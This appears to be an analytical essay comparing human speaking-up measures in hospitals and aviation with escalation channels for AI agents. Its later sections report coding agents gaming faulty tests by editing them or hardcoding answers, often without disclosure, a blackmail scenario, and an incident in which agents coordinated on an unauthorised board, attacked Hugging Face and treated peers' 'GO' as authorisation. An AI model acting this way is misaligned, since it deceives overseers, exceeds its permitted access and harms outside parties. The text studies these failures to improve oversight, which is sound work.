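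An independent party is more useful when the decision-maker has already failed to respond. England is introducing a way to request an independent review under Martha's Rule, named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021. *Martha's Rule and the perioperative team* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Martha's mother had repeatedly warned that her daughter was getting worse, and that an inquest found Martha would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier. The rule lets any staff member, patient or relative request a review by a separate team. It also requires staff to ask every inpatient each day whether they feel better or worse. English acute hospitals must have all of this in place by 31 March 2027.

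*Getting rights right* argues that a right to a second opinion does not address the original problem, which included clinicians' unwillingness to listen and reconsider. The objection is fair if a hospital treats the second opinion as a substitute for listening. But relatives still need the right, because a sick child cannot wait for a ward's culture to improve.

Some challenges should go only to the independent party. If a monitor suspects that a supervisor is stealing from the company, telling the supervisor first would give them time to destroy the evidence. In most other cases, the decision-maker should also be told, because they understand the task best.

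Sending a serious challenge to both the decision-maker and a reviewer helps little unless the reviewer judges it independently. Suppose the decision-maker wrongly rejects 40 percent of correct challenges. If an independent reviewer would wrongly reject 30 percent of those, both reject 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percent, of correct challenges. If the reviewer repeats the decision-maker's verdict 95 percent of the time, both reject 38 percent, which is barely better than the decision-maker alone. The reviewer should therefore receive the original evidence and record a judgement before seeing the decision-maker's.

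The procedure must also name who settles a disagreement. For the Harlow Packaging payment, that is the finance director, even if the monitor sends its evidence to her and the supervisor at the same time.

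## Do rules and training make people speak up?

The finance director can settle the question of the Harlow payment only if somebody brings it to her. Airlines and hospitals have tried to get staff to raise concerns by encouraging them, training them and writing rules. Researchers have tested several of these efforts, and the results are relevant to whether speaking up should be required or left to judgement.

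### The case for procedure and the case for judgement

People who favour a required step argue that rank and stress impair judgement when a challenge matters most. The first officer at Resolute Bay was junior to the captain and already overloaded when he had to decide whether to press his objection. A rule lets rested people make that decision in advance. It also makes the challenge less personal, and an airline can count how often its crews break a rule much more easily than how often they use poor judgement.

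People who prefer judgement to rules reply that rules can't foresee most dangerous situations. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) cites a 16-year study of aircraft that ran off the runway. In that study, 52 percent of the landing cases followed a stable approach, so a rule that checks stability during the approach would not have caught them. Rules also fail when the people meant to follow them don't believe in them. Blajev and Curtis quote Tony Kern, a pilot and psychologist, who holds that "culture will nearly always trump policy, at least in the long run". A rule can also replace thought, as it seems to have done for the MD-82 first officer who called out the correct flap setting when the flaps were not set.

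This disagreement is partly about numbers. The share of harm a rule prevents is the share of dangerous situations it covers, times the share of those in which people follow it, times the share in which following it prevents the harm. If a rule covers half the situations, people follow it in 40 percent of those, and following it works three times in four, it prevents 15 percent of the harm. Sceptics expect the first two shares to be low. Defenders can answer that people who rely on judgement also speak up in only some situations when nobody tells them to. The airline staff whom Bienefeld and Grote surveyed put that share at about half.

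### Four separate measures

Discussions of "speaking up" often lump together four measures that work in different ways.

| Measure | What it changes | Example on a landing approach |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The monitor may speak without penalty | The airline promises not to punish anyone for a go-around |
| Training | The monitor knows how to speak | Crews practise challenging the captain in a simulator |
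| Duty | The monitor must speak when a condition is met | The first officer must call "go around" if the approach is unstable at 500 feet |
| Automatic trigger | Nobody has to choose to speak | A computer voice announces that the approach is unstable |

A monitor who is permitted but not required to speak up must still notice the problem, judge it serious and work out what to say. Training helps with working out what to say. A duty to report defines what counts as serious, but a person still has to act on it. An automatic trigger doesn't depend on a person to act, but it does need a sensor that can detect the problem and a recipient who will listen.

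### Workshops and simulators

The most encouraging result for training comes from *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, a 2009 study by Pian-Smith and colleagues. Forty anaesthesia residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists, took part in simulated operations in which a senior anaesthetist, a surgeon and a nurse each gave them something to question. Between scenarios, instructors taught them the two-challenge rule and how to state their own view and then ask about the other person's. Afterwards the residents challenged the senior doctors more often and more effectively, but their challenges to the nurse did not clearly improve.

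We would expect this result if the rule helps people overcome rank. But the study compared the residents only with themselves before the lesson and had no untrained group. The second scenario came soon after the lesson, when the residents had just learned what the instructors wanted. The improvement may be partly due to practice, and it might not have lasted until a real operation months later.

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a stricter test. Between 2008 and 2011, 71 practising anaesthetists took a mandatory crisis-management course at a simulation centre in Boston. The researchers randomly assigned them to attend a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before or after a scenario in which a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each raised an issue. The two groups did not differ significantly in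 how they spoke up.

But with about 35 people in each group, the trial could have missed a useful effect. If 40 percent of anaesthetists speak up without training, the workshop would have to raise that to about 73 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The participants were also experienced specialists, whose habits may be harder to change than residents' habits. The trial is therefore good evidence that a short workshop doesn't transform behaviour, but weak evidence that training has no effect.

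The obstacles the anaesthetists mentioned most often were uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of other team members, familiarity with the person they would be challenging, respect for that person's experience, and expected repercussions. A workshop on wording can do little about uncertainty. But the anaesthetists also said that having a set formula for speaking up helped, so scripts such as CUS may still be worth teaching.

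Newer studies have not settled whether training makes people speak up. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* (2026), a review, describes a randomised trial by Stutz and colleagues in Swiss operating rooms. They gave 54 doctors and anaesthetic nurses simulation training on hygiene and isolation measures, and showed 31 others a video. Neither method significantly improved psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without being humiliated or punished. The simulation group did report more willingness to speak up, and liked its training better. But people who report willingness on a questionnaire may not interrupt a surgeon in practice, and those who enjoyed a course may answer its questionnaire more generously.

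Many of the courses are also tiny. *Systematically analyzing behavior change techniques used in 44 interventions* (2025) covers programmes against unprofessional behaviour among health workers, several of which aim to improve speaking up. One is a single two-hour session for 20 nurses, another is ten daily sessions for 14 nurses, and a third is eight sessions for 30. Studies this small can show that a course is practical, but they would be unlikely to detect anything but a large change in behaviour. The courses also vary too much to support a single conclusion about whether training works.

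### A duty that crews rarely carry out

Aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, and airlines generally have a written rule, with numerical limits, that requires a go-around when an approach is unstable below a set height. But as the report on Flight 6560 noted, crews continue nearly all such approaches to a landing. By Blajev and Curtis's figures, roughly 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and crews go around on about 12 of them, or 3 percent.

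To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots anonymously. In the previous five years, some had only gone around, some had only continued an unstable approach to landing, and just over half had done both. The researchers randomly assigned the pilots who had done both to recall their latest example of one or the other, which makes it less likely that the two groups differed in personality or experience. The table gives these pilots' average answers on a scale from 1 to 6.

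| Statement | Recalled going around | Recalled continuing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| I could anticipate a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| The company would support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| I am generally willing to challenge the crew | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| I was fatigued | 2.75 | 2.92 |

Pilots who continued and pilots who did not differed by far the most in how dangerous they thought the situation was. They did not differ reliably in fatigue or in their general willingness to challenge colleagues. So most crews probably continued because they believed they could manage, and more courage would not have changed that. Rank still played some part, because pilots who continued were more likely to say that the authority structure in the cockpit had inhibited them.

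Some of the difference in perceived danger reflected actual conditions. The pilots who went around reported more deviations from the flight path (70 percent, against 49 percent for those who continued), more cases of poor visibility and more contaminated runways. This supports the use of judgement, since crews responded to conditions that the rule ignores. But memory may also have affected the answers, because an approach that ended in a normal landing looks safer afterwards. The pilots who continued also tended to agree that they should not have made the decision they did, scoring 4.15 on that statement, against 1.43 for those who had gone around.

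Among pilots who went around, 56 percent recalled somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who continued the approach. Blajev and Curtis treat this as evidence that communication matters. The evidence is partly circular, because a go-around usually begins with somebody calling for one, but it suggests that on most continued approaches nobody prompted the crew to go around.

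Many pilots also disagreed with the rule that an approach must be stable at 1,000 feet. On average, they thought an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, and that they could still correct its speed and rate of descent at about 500. They also have a good reason to hesitate to go around, because about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding a limit on the aircraft's performance.

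Their managers gave them little reason to change. In a parallel survey of 128 airline managers, only 34 would estimate how often crews across the industry comply with the go-around policy, and their average guess was 20 percent, about seven times the actual rate. The policy calls for a go-around when an approach breaks one limit, but airlines often set their flight-data software to report an unstable approach only if it broke more than one, so a crew that continued would often hear nothing about it. Few managers answered the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most.

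A couple of airlines told the researchers off the record that their compliance was close to 100 percent. If that is true, the duty can work, and the 3 percent figure reflects how airlines manage it more than how well duties work in general. But the claim is unverified, and there is no account of what those airlines do differently.

### Rewriting the rule

Blajev and Curtis would keep the duty but let crews adjust it within limits they agree in advance. Suppose a policy requires a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway with a slight headwind, the crew could agree before the descent to allow ten seconds. On a short, contaminated runway, they would confirm the seven-second limit. The crew can then use its judgement at a quiet moment, and both pilots know the limit before either has to enforce it.

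They would also replace conditional calls with active ones. A pilot makes a conditional call only when something is wrong, so silence may mean that all is well, that the pilot missed the problem or that the pilot was afraid to mention it. A pilot makes an active call on every approach, so its absence is itself a warning. Slides for the *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* set out a sequence:

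| Height | If the aircraft meets the criteria | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | "1000, configured" | "1000, not configured" |
| 500 feet | "500, stable" | "500, not stable" |
| 300 feet | "300, stable" | "300, go-around" |

The first two calls describe the aircraft's state and leave time to correct it. The call at 300 feet is a command. Blajev and Curtis suggest that the pilot could repeat "unstable" every 100 feet in between, as a ground-proximity warning repeats until the danger has passed. Pilots have a duty to make active calls but can still neglect them, as they did with the routine altitude callouts in NASA's cockpit observations.

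Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* describes a redesign along these lines that the airline has tried. The policy keeps 500 feet as the goal for a stable approach but sets a separate limit at 200 feet, so a crew has time to stabilise the aircraft before a go-around becomes necessary. For landings, the policy added calls that pilots must repeat until they have resolved the problem. The airline's rate of unstable approaches that continued to a landing fell from 1.10 in 2019 to 0.36, a drop of 67 percent, although the company's headline gives 74 percent.

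Much of that fall may come from the change in the limit. An approach that is unstable at 400 feet and stable at 200 would break a 500-foot limit but not the new one. The same is true of landings. Between 2021 and 2023, 153 aircraft touched down more than 3,000 feet along the runway, but only 2 passed the new limit. The change in limits less easily explains why the rate of approaches well above the glide path fell from 1.65 to 0.37, and the rate of landings at high speed from 1.58 to 0.31. However, the airline introduced the policy as the pandemic began, when lighter traffic may have made approaches easier, and it offers no comparison with another airline. The figures are consistent with the sensible idea that crews follow a rule more often once it matches what they consider dangerous, but that idea still needs a proper test.

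### Emergency teams that staff did not call

Hospitals have tested a similar duty in a large randomised trial. A medical emergency team is a group of specialists whom ward staff can call to a patient who is getting worse, before the patient's heart stops. Staff call the team when the patient meets set criteria, such as very low blood pressure, or when they are seriously worried. In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, the MERIT study investigators (2005) randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team and 11 to carry on as usual, then counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care over six months.

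Staff in the hospitals with the new system called for emergency help 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of bad outcomes was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the system and 5.9 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The teams may have had too little chance to help. Hillman and colleagues, who ran the trial, point out that staff underused the teams for patients who met the criteria, and the commentary *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?* notes that staff referred only a minority of them. Even when a patient who had met the criteria went on to have a cardiac arrest, staff in the hospitals with teams had not called the team beforehand in 30 percent of cases.

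If 60 percent of the patients who came to harm had met the criteria in time (a), staff called the team for 40 percent of those (c), and a timely call would have prevented a third of the harm (e), then the system would have prevented a × c × e, or 8 percent, of bad outcomes. A trial with 23 hospitals could easily miss an effect that small. The true values could be quite different, and the teams may not have helped the patients they saw. The commentary suggests more sensitive criteria and more frequent checks, which would raise a, and a larger trial, which would be better able to detect a small effect.

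Raising c takes more than a written rule. The editorial *Recognising and responding to acute illness in patients in hospital* draws lessons from a hospital where the system took time to establish. Staff had to be taught why abnormal readings matter, junior staff needed support to make the call, and senior staff needed a "non-negotiable obligation" to come to the bedside. The MERIT hospitals had only a short time to do all this.

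Some hospitals that got more calls saw better results. In Pittsburgh, DeVita and colleagues reported that objective criteria raised calls from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 admissions, and that cardiac arrests fell by 17 percent. The study compared results over time, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the improvement. Still, the Pittsburgh call rate was about three times that of the MERIT hospitals, so the two studies may have tested quite different amounts of the same treatment.

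### How far each measure goes

Permission to speak up probably removes an obstacle but doesn't give people a reason to speak. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* (2024) surveyed health-care trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Of the 771 who had worked in clinical settings, 88.3 percent had had a safety concern in the previous month, and more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. Those who found their workplace encouraging were more likely to speak up, but speaking up successfully may also lead people to see their workplace as encouraging. In the survey of pilots, between 3 and 7 percent of each group said that their company reprimands pilots for going around (abandoning a landing), and most expected its support, yet nearly all unstable approaches still ended in a landing.

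People can also have formal permission to speak up in a culture that discourages it. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (2025) cites a review by Lee and colleagues in which hierarchy led East Asian nurses to prefer formal reporting systems to telling a colleague directly. A report filed after the shift may help later patients, but it comes too late to help the patient who prompted it.

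The evidence on training supports a short-term gain in speaking up among residents in a simulator, and little more. A duty to speak up appears to increase challenges when people accept the limit that triggers it and someone checks whether they comply. On its own, a duty can have compliance as low as 3 percent. The go-around figures and the MERIT trial don't show that crews or nurses would do better without a duty, because neither compared a duty with free judgement.

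The case for automatic triggers is the strongest, although nobody has isolated their effect. Blajev and Curtis think that automated warnings of an unstable approach could be the most effective way to improve go-around decisions, but this is a prediction. The Kaiser Permanente programme, in which software raised the alarm, had promising results, but its dedicated nurses may account for much of the benefit. An automatic trigger guarantees that a challenge is sent, but how the receiver responds is a separate problem.

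No study appears to have compared a duty to speak with permission to speak while holding everything else equal. In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) devised a suitable scenario in which residents faced a senior anaesthetist who made wrong decisions during an airway emergency. Researchers could give every resident the same training and readings, then randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would be allowed to speak if concerned, the second would be required to speak when the patient's oxygen fell below a set level, and in the third an alarm would issue the challenge instead of the resident.

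The trial should count wrong decisions that the senior doctor reverses and right decisions that somebody needlessly interrupts. It should also include a danger the rule doesn't cover, such as a drug allergy. If residents with a duty noticed the allergy less often than the others, that would support the claim that rules replace thought, which so far rests mostly on anecdotes. Detecting a rise from 40 to 60 percent between two groups would take about 97 people in each, or about 290 for three groups. That is about four times as many people as Raemer and colleagues had.

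### What carries over to AI agents

Some of these obstacles depend on human working life. An AI agent has no career or working relationships to protect, so it probably lacks the fear that a promise not to punish challenges is meant to address. Permission may still matter, because developers train models to stay within their instructions, and a model may treat an objection as outside its task unless someone has authorised it. Fatigue should matter less for AI agents too, and it did not distinguish the two groups of pilots.

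In the experiments with medical hints and the senior clinician agent, AI models deferred to rank even though they had no career at stake. Of the anaesthetists' five obstacles, expected repercussions should mostly disappear with AI agents, but uncertainty about the issue and respect for experience should remain. Encouragement did not help in the clinical pipeline, so it is unlikely to solve the problem alone.

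The null result for a 50-minute workshop is almost no evidence about how well training would work on a model. Fine-tuning can involve thousands of examples, it changes every copy at once, and its effects don't fade from one shift to the next. But models, like people, may learn a formula without learning when it applies, which also limited the Qwen model trained on the cost rule.

The findings about duties apply most directly when the duty is a sentence in a prompt. Suppose a monitor's prompt requires it to object to any irreversible deletion. The monitor can decide that a particular deletion is reversible, much as a pilot decides that a particular unstable approach is manageable. If a program instead checks every deletion command and sends the challenge itself, the duty becomes an automatic trigger, and c is close to 1 for whatever the program can recognise. Software developers can make this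 change far more cheaply than airlines can refit aircraft, but it does not raise a, the share of dangerous situations that the rule covers.

Active calls should be useful for AI monitors, as they are in a cockpit, because a missing report is easy to detect. For example, a monitor could be required to report whether the row counts match before each stage of a database migration. But a language model can write "checked, no problems" without checking, so the report should include both counts, and a program should compare them.

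The lesson from the airline managers applies directly to AI developers. If a developer's dashboard reports agents only when they break two rules at once, the developer will not learn how often they break just one. If the agents' logs later become training examples, the next model may also learn to continue, even without fear or fatigue as a cause.

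## Does a reporting channel change what AI agents do?

Experiments with AI agents can come closer than studies of people to separating the effect of a duty to speak from the effect of permission to speak, because researchers can run the same model on the same task many times and change only its tools or instructions. Recent experiments have used this method to test an escalation channel, a dedicated tool or route for reporting a concern instead of proceeding.

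The concern an agent could report is often a broken test. A coding agent typically works until its program passes a set of tests. If one of those tests is wrong, a correct program will fail it, and the agent can report the problem, give up or cheat. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task.

### Nine problems with faulty tests

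In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models from five companies nine hard programming problems with faulty tests. For example, one problem accepts any sequence with the smallest possible sum, but its test accepts only one such sequence. In another, one of the expected answers breaks the problem's rules.

Some agents had a reporting tool with fields for the type of issue, an assessment of the problem, the approaches tried and a recommendation for a human reviewer. An agent that filed a report got an automatic receipt, which did not indicate whether the report was justified. Some agents had a written policy in their workspace that listed forbidden practices, such as changing the tests. Others had both the tool and the policy, or neither, and a final group had only a short instruction in the prompt to avoid reward hacking. Each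 model attempted each problem five times under each condition, for a total of 360 runs per condition.

A run counted as reward hacking if the agent changed a test file or hardcoded an answer (wrote a program that returned a stored answer instead of computing one). The third column of the table gives the rate recalculated from Gomez's audit, leaving out runs in which the agent changed a test but also submitted a correct solution.

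| Condition | Reward hacking | Leaving out test changes with a correct solution | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 15.3% | No tool |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 4.7% | No tool |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 3.6% | 26.4% |
| Short instruction | 16.9% | 7.8% | No tool |

The tool alone cut reward hacking by about a third, from 23.6 to 15.0 percent. The policy alone cut it by more than half, to 9.7 percent, and the two together cut it by 78 percent, to about 5.2 percent. If each removed the same proportion of hacking with the other present as it did alone, the combination would leave about 6.2 percent (23.6 × (15.0 ÷ 23.6) × (9.7 ÷ 23.6)). The actual figure is close to that, so there is little sign that either one needs the other to work.

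Agents solved about as many problems with both the reporting tool and the policy (52.5 percent) as with neither (50.6 percent), though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed 24 reports when it had both, and in ten of those runs it also submitted a correct solution.

These results come from only nine problems, one of which accounted for 31 of the 85 cases of reward hacking in the runs with neither measure. Gomez treats the claim that the results generalise as suggestive. She also screened 14 models and kept those that hacked in at least 8 percent of runs, so the results provide little evidence about models that rarely cheat. Because she used the screening runs as the baseline, a model that only just qualified, such as Kimi K2.7 Code with four hacks in 45 runs, would probably have hacked somewhat less often the next time even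 with neither measure.

### Correcting a test without telling anyone

Much of what the experiment counts as reward hacking is arguably agents correcting wrong tests, which breaks the policy's rule but doesn't fake a result. Agents changed test files in 95 runs across the four main conditions, and in 70 of those they had written a correct solution.

The tool looks less useful to a developer who already has a policy if we exclude runs in which agents changed tests even though their solutions were already correct. Without those runs, reward hacking falls from 4.7 percent with the policy alone to 3.6 percent with both, a difference of four runs in 360. Most of the tool's added benefit therefore came from fewer agents making these changes.

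That is still useful, because the agents disclosed the changes in only 3 of the 95 submissions. In ten runs, all by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the altered test accepted a wrong answer, and none of those submissions disclosed the change. A developer who sees a pass cannot tell whether the agent repaired the test or cheated unless the agent reports the change or a program compares the files.

The distinction also helps explain why the written policy did better than the short instruction. Both greatly reduced hardcoding, from 50 runs to 12 with the policy and 17 with the instruction. But runs with changed tests fell from 35 to 23 with the policy and rose to 44 with the instruction. The policy explicitly forbade changing tests, while the instruction defined reward hacking as passing without "a correct, general solution". An agent with such a solution could therefore change a test without breaking the instruction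 as written, which happened in 33 of the 44 runs.

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the short instruction doubled the measured rate of reward hacking, from 24.4 to 48.9 percent. The whole increase came from the model changing tests, and its solution was correct every time it did so. The policy may have worked better more because it named the specific act than because it was longer. A pilot likewise has less to interpret in a measured limit than in an instruction to speak up when concerned.

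### The two models that kept hacking

Six of the eight models stopped reward hacking altogether when they had both the tool and the policy. The other two, both made by Google, did some reward hacking under every condition.

| Model | Neither | Tool | Policy | Both | Runs with a report, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 22.2% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 0% | 35.6% |
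| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 17.8% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.8% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 0% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 8.9% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 37.8% | 31.1% | 24.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.4% | 28.9% | 31.1% | 17.8% | 0% |

Each cell has 45 runs, so a difference of a few points means little. Gemini 3.5 Flash's apparent rise with the tool alone and with the policy alone is a difference of two or three runs.

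Gemini 3.1 Pro filed more reports and hacked more than any other model. With both measures in place, it filed a report in 24 runs and hacked in none of them. It hacked in 11 of the other 21 runs, or 52 percent, which is close to its rate with neither measure. So the option to report may have made little difference in the runs where it didn't report. But those runs are not a random sample, since the model may have reported on some problems and hacked on others.

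Gemini 3.5 Flash never used the tool in the combined condition, although its prompt included an instruction to escalate when the task conflicted with the policy. The model had the relevant information, and its visible reasoning correctly described the fault in 148 of 225 runs across all five conditions.

Gomez suggests that the Gemini family may be more resistant to prompts and tools of this kind. Its two models made 85 of the 95 test changes. The three OpenAI models made only one, perhaps partly because they had no text editor. The lack of an editor cannot fully explain the difference, because Claude Fable 5 had an editor and changed no tests.

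### A tool that came with encouragement

Gomez points out that her experiment gave agents the reporting tool and advice to use it at the same time. In both conditions with the tool, the prompt described reporting as "always preferable to gaming the tests" and as a normal part of responsible work. The fall from 23.6 to 15.0 percent could therefore come from the tool or the advice.

The combined condition also differed from the others in its wording. With the policy alone, an agent that found a conflict was told not to complete the task. In the combined condition, it was told that it "must escalate rather than proceed" and that escalating would not count as failing. Part of the improvement may come from replacing a ban with an instruction the agent could carry out.

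This change also makes the experiment a rough comparison between permission to report and a duty to report. Agents reported in 16.4 percent of runs when the prompt encouraged reporting and in 26.4 percent when it required reporting in case of conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 7 reports to 21, and GPT-5.3-Codex from 5 to 16. But the duty and the policy document were added together, so either could have caused the increase. The agent also had to decide for itself whether there was a conflict, and written duties for pilots have the same weakness.

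Two further conditions would help separate the effect of the tool from that of the encouragement. One would offer the tool with a neutral description. The other would give the same encouragement without the tool and ask agents to report problems in their submitted answers, which they could already do but seldom did unasked. A developer who only wants less cheating can use the tool and the encouragement together, but the experiment does not show that adding the tool alone is enough.

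Gomez also argues that the channel redirects agents from cheating to reporting, because 152 of the 154 reports came from runs without any reward hacking. But the agents that reported might not have cheated anyway, which weakens this evidence. Adding the tool to the policy produced 95 reports but only 16 fewer cases of hacking. Unless the tool also caused some hacking, most of those reports came from runs that would not have involved hacking under the policy alone.

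### Blackmail and broken tests

An earlier study by Gomez, *From surveillance to signalling* (2025), found a much larger effect. Gomez tested ten frontier models in a scenario where an agent could resort to blackmail. With an escalation channel, the rate of harmful actions fell from 38.73 percent to 1.21 percent. The idea came from situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to reduce crime by changing the circumstances in which people are tempted to commit it.

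That is a fall of 97 percent, compared with 36 percent for the tool alone in the coding experiment. The difference may be because models readily recognise blackmail as wrong and take an alternative when they have one, while changing a faulty test can look like ordinary debugging. This is a guess, because the tasks and the sets of models also differed. The coding experiment gives better evidence about causes because it varied the channel and the policy separately.

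### How accurate the reports were

Besides reducing cheating, a report can show the developer what to fix. Gomez compared the reports with passive monitoring, in which GPT-4o searched each agent's visible reasoning and code comments for complaints about the tests. She then had GPT-4o check whether each complaint or report matched the known fault.

Of the 154 reports, 153 (99.4 percent) identified the actual fault. Monitoring found a complaint in 797 of the 1,800 runs, and 684 of those complaints (85.8 percent) were correct. Nearly all the correct reports also described the right behaviour, so a developer could act on them.

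However, monitoring correctly identified the fault in 275 of the 720 runs where agents had the tool, while reports did so in 153. Together they identified it in 348 runs, 73 more than monitoring alone. A developer who relied only on reports would have missed the fault in 195 runs where the agent's reasoning described it.

The 99.4 percent figure also doesn't measure how often agents would report faults that don't exist, because every problem they could report on had a faulty test. Gomez ran nine sound problems as a check, but only in the condition with neither the tool nor the policy. Nobody has measured the rate of false reports, which matters because false reports, like a monitor's false alarms, can outnumber true ones when real faults are rare. When agents compete with one another, some may also file false reports on purpose.

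How well monitoring works depends on how much of a model's reasoning is visible. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly described the fault in 46 of its submitted answers, but monitoring found it in only 23 of its reasoning traces. An agent may have noticed a problem even when a monitor finds no complaint in its reasoning.

### The July 2026 incident

The coding agents in this experiment had a clear way to contact a person and were encouraged to use it. Agents at OpenAI had neither in July 2026, when the company was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Many of the tasks were impossible as set. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

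These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They used an AI classifier to search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, or had tried to. Of the ten hits, between three and six were real, which is at most about one transcript in 200. None of those agents alerted anyone.

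An AI system that analysed these few cases gave three main reasons:

- Some agents thought reporting was not their task. One wondered whether to report exposed credentials and decided that this was outside its job.
- Others saw no easy route to a person. One asked itself, "We can notify? No user." Agents that made such remarks did not go on to look for a route.
- Some raised the problem with the other agents instead. One found a private key in a log and posted a call for urgent containment on the shared board.

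Both the count and the reasons are uncertain. Most transcripts were too long for the researchers to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could have misled the researchers without their noticing. The search could have missed cases, and an agent may have considered telling someone without writing it down. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would still be a small share of the agents involved.

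In the samples METR examined, the agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, so thinking the attack was allowed does not explain their silence. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Asking one another for permission

The agents did challenge one another, although they did not approach humans. They had developed conventions for asking others to hold or veto an action. One agent considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access but was unsure whether that was ethical, so it asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

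In this exchange, a question reached agents that could answer it, and an answer changed the decision. But those agents had no authority over the systems they were discussing, and most were taking part in the same attack. The veto stopped one email but did not stop the attack.

Agents also allowed too little time for objections. One agent proposed a risky step, said it would proceed unless somebody vetoed it, and allowed about 40 seconds for replies. Nobody answered, and it went ahead.

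OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another case. An agent paused because it thought it should not harm real systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The first agent was right to hesitate, and if it had asked a person at OpenAI whether to continue, they would presumably have said no.

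Some agents refused to take part in the attack, and one of them called it "clearly unethical". The other agents could still carry on without them.

These exchanges suggest that the agents could recognise a doubtful action and ask for a decision on it. The incident doesn't show whether they would have asked a human if they had had a tool for it, because no comparable group of agents had one. An agent set on passing its test might also have avoided the tool, because using it would end its run.

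### Tasks without a safe exit

OpenAI names "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of the causes of the incident. Before it happened, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 tasks, 22 percent of the total, made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The unsolved tasks were not necessarily impossible, but agents that were stuck on their own tasks were evidently the most likely to turn to the board.

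Many agents already had an answer that the scoring program would have accepted. They wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had obtained it, so they continued for days without improving their score. Gomez argues that if the agents had reported this belief, a human could have corrected it. That is plausible, but these agents would have had to admit that they had got the answer by cheating, whereas the agents in her experiment were reporting a fault in somebody else's test. In her data, agents disclosed none of the ten cases in which an altered test had passed a wrong answer.

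OpenAI proposes to make more use in training of graders that assess how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

A reporting channel could change what an agent does if the grader rewards correct reports. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that a task is broken, and that a cheat would pass the test 30 percent of the time. If the grader gives one point for passing and nothing for anything else, cheating scores 0.3 points on average, honest work scores at most 0.1, and reporting the problem scores nothing. If the grader also gives a point for correctly identifying a broken task, reporting scores 0.9 on average. A cheat that nearly always worked would still score higher, so the grader must also penalise cheating that it detects.

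The same reward could teach a model to call hard tasks broken. Suppose an agent thinks a task has a 40 percent chance of being broken, and that it could solve the task half the time if it isn't. Attempting the task earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points on average, while reporting it as broken earns 0.4. If the grader deducts half a point for a false report, reporting earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 points, so attempting the task is the better choice.

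To apply such a penalty, the grader has to identify which tasks are broken. If nobody has ever solved a task, even the developer may not know whether it is broken. Developers could break some tasks on purpose so that they know the right answer, though models might learn to recognise only those kinds of fault. OpenAI gives no measurements of how well its graders work. Models also don't yet reliably stop when they should. Gomez cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which 13 models faced tasks they could not complete, and most of them recognised less than half the time that they should stop.

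Training and a reporting channel could complement each other. A channel needs no retraining, so a developer can add one to another company's model. But OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the model responsible for most of the attack. Gomez thinks a habit learned this way may be harder to redirect with a tool and a prompt.

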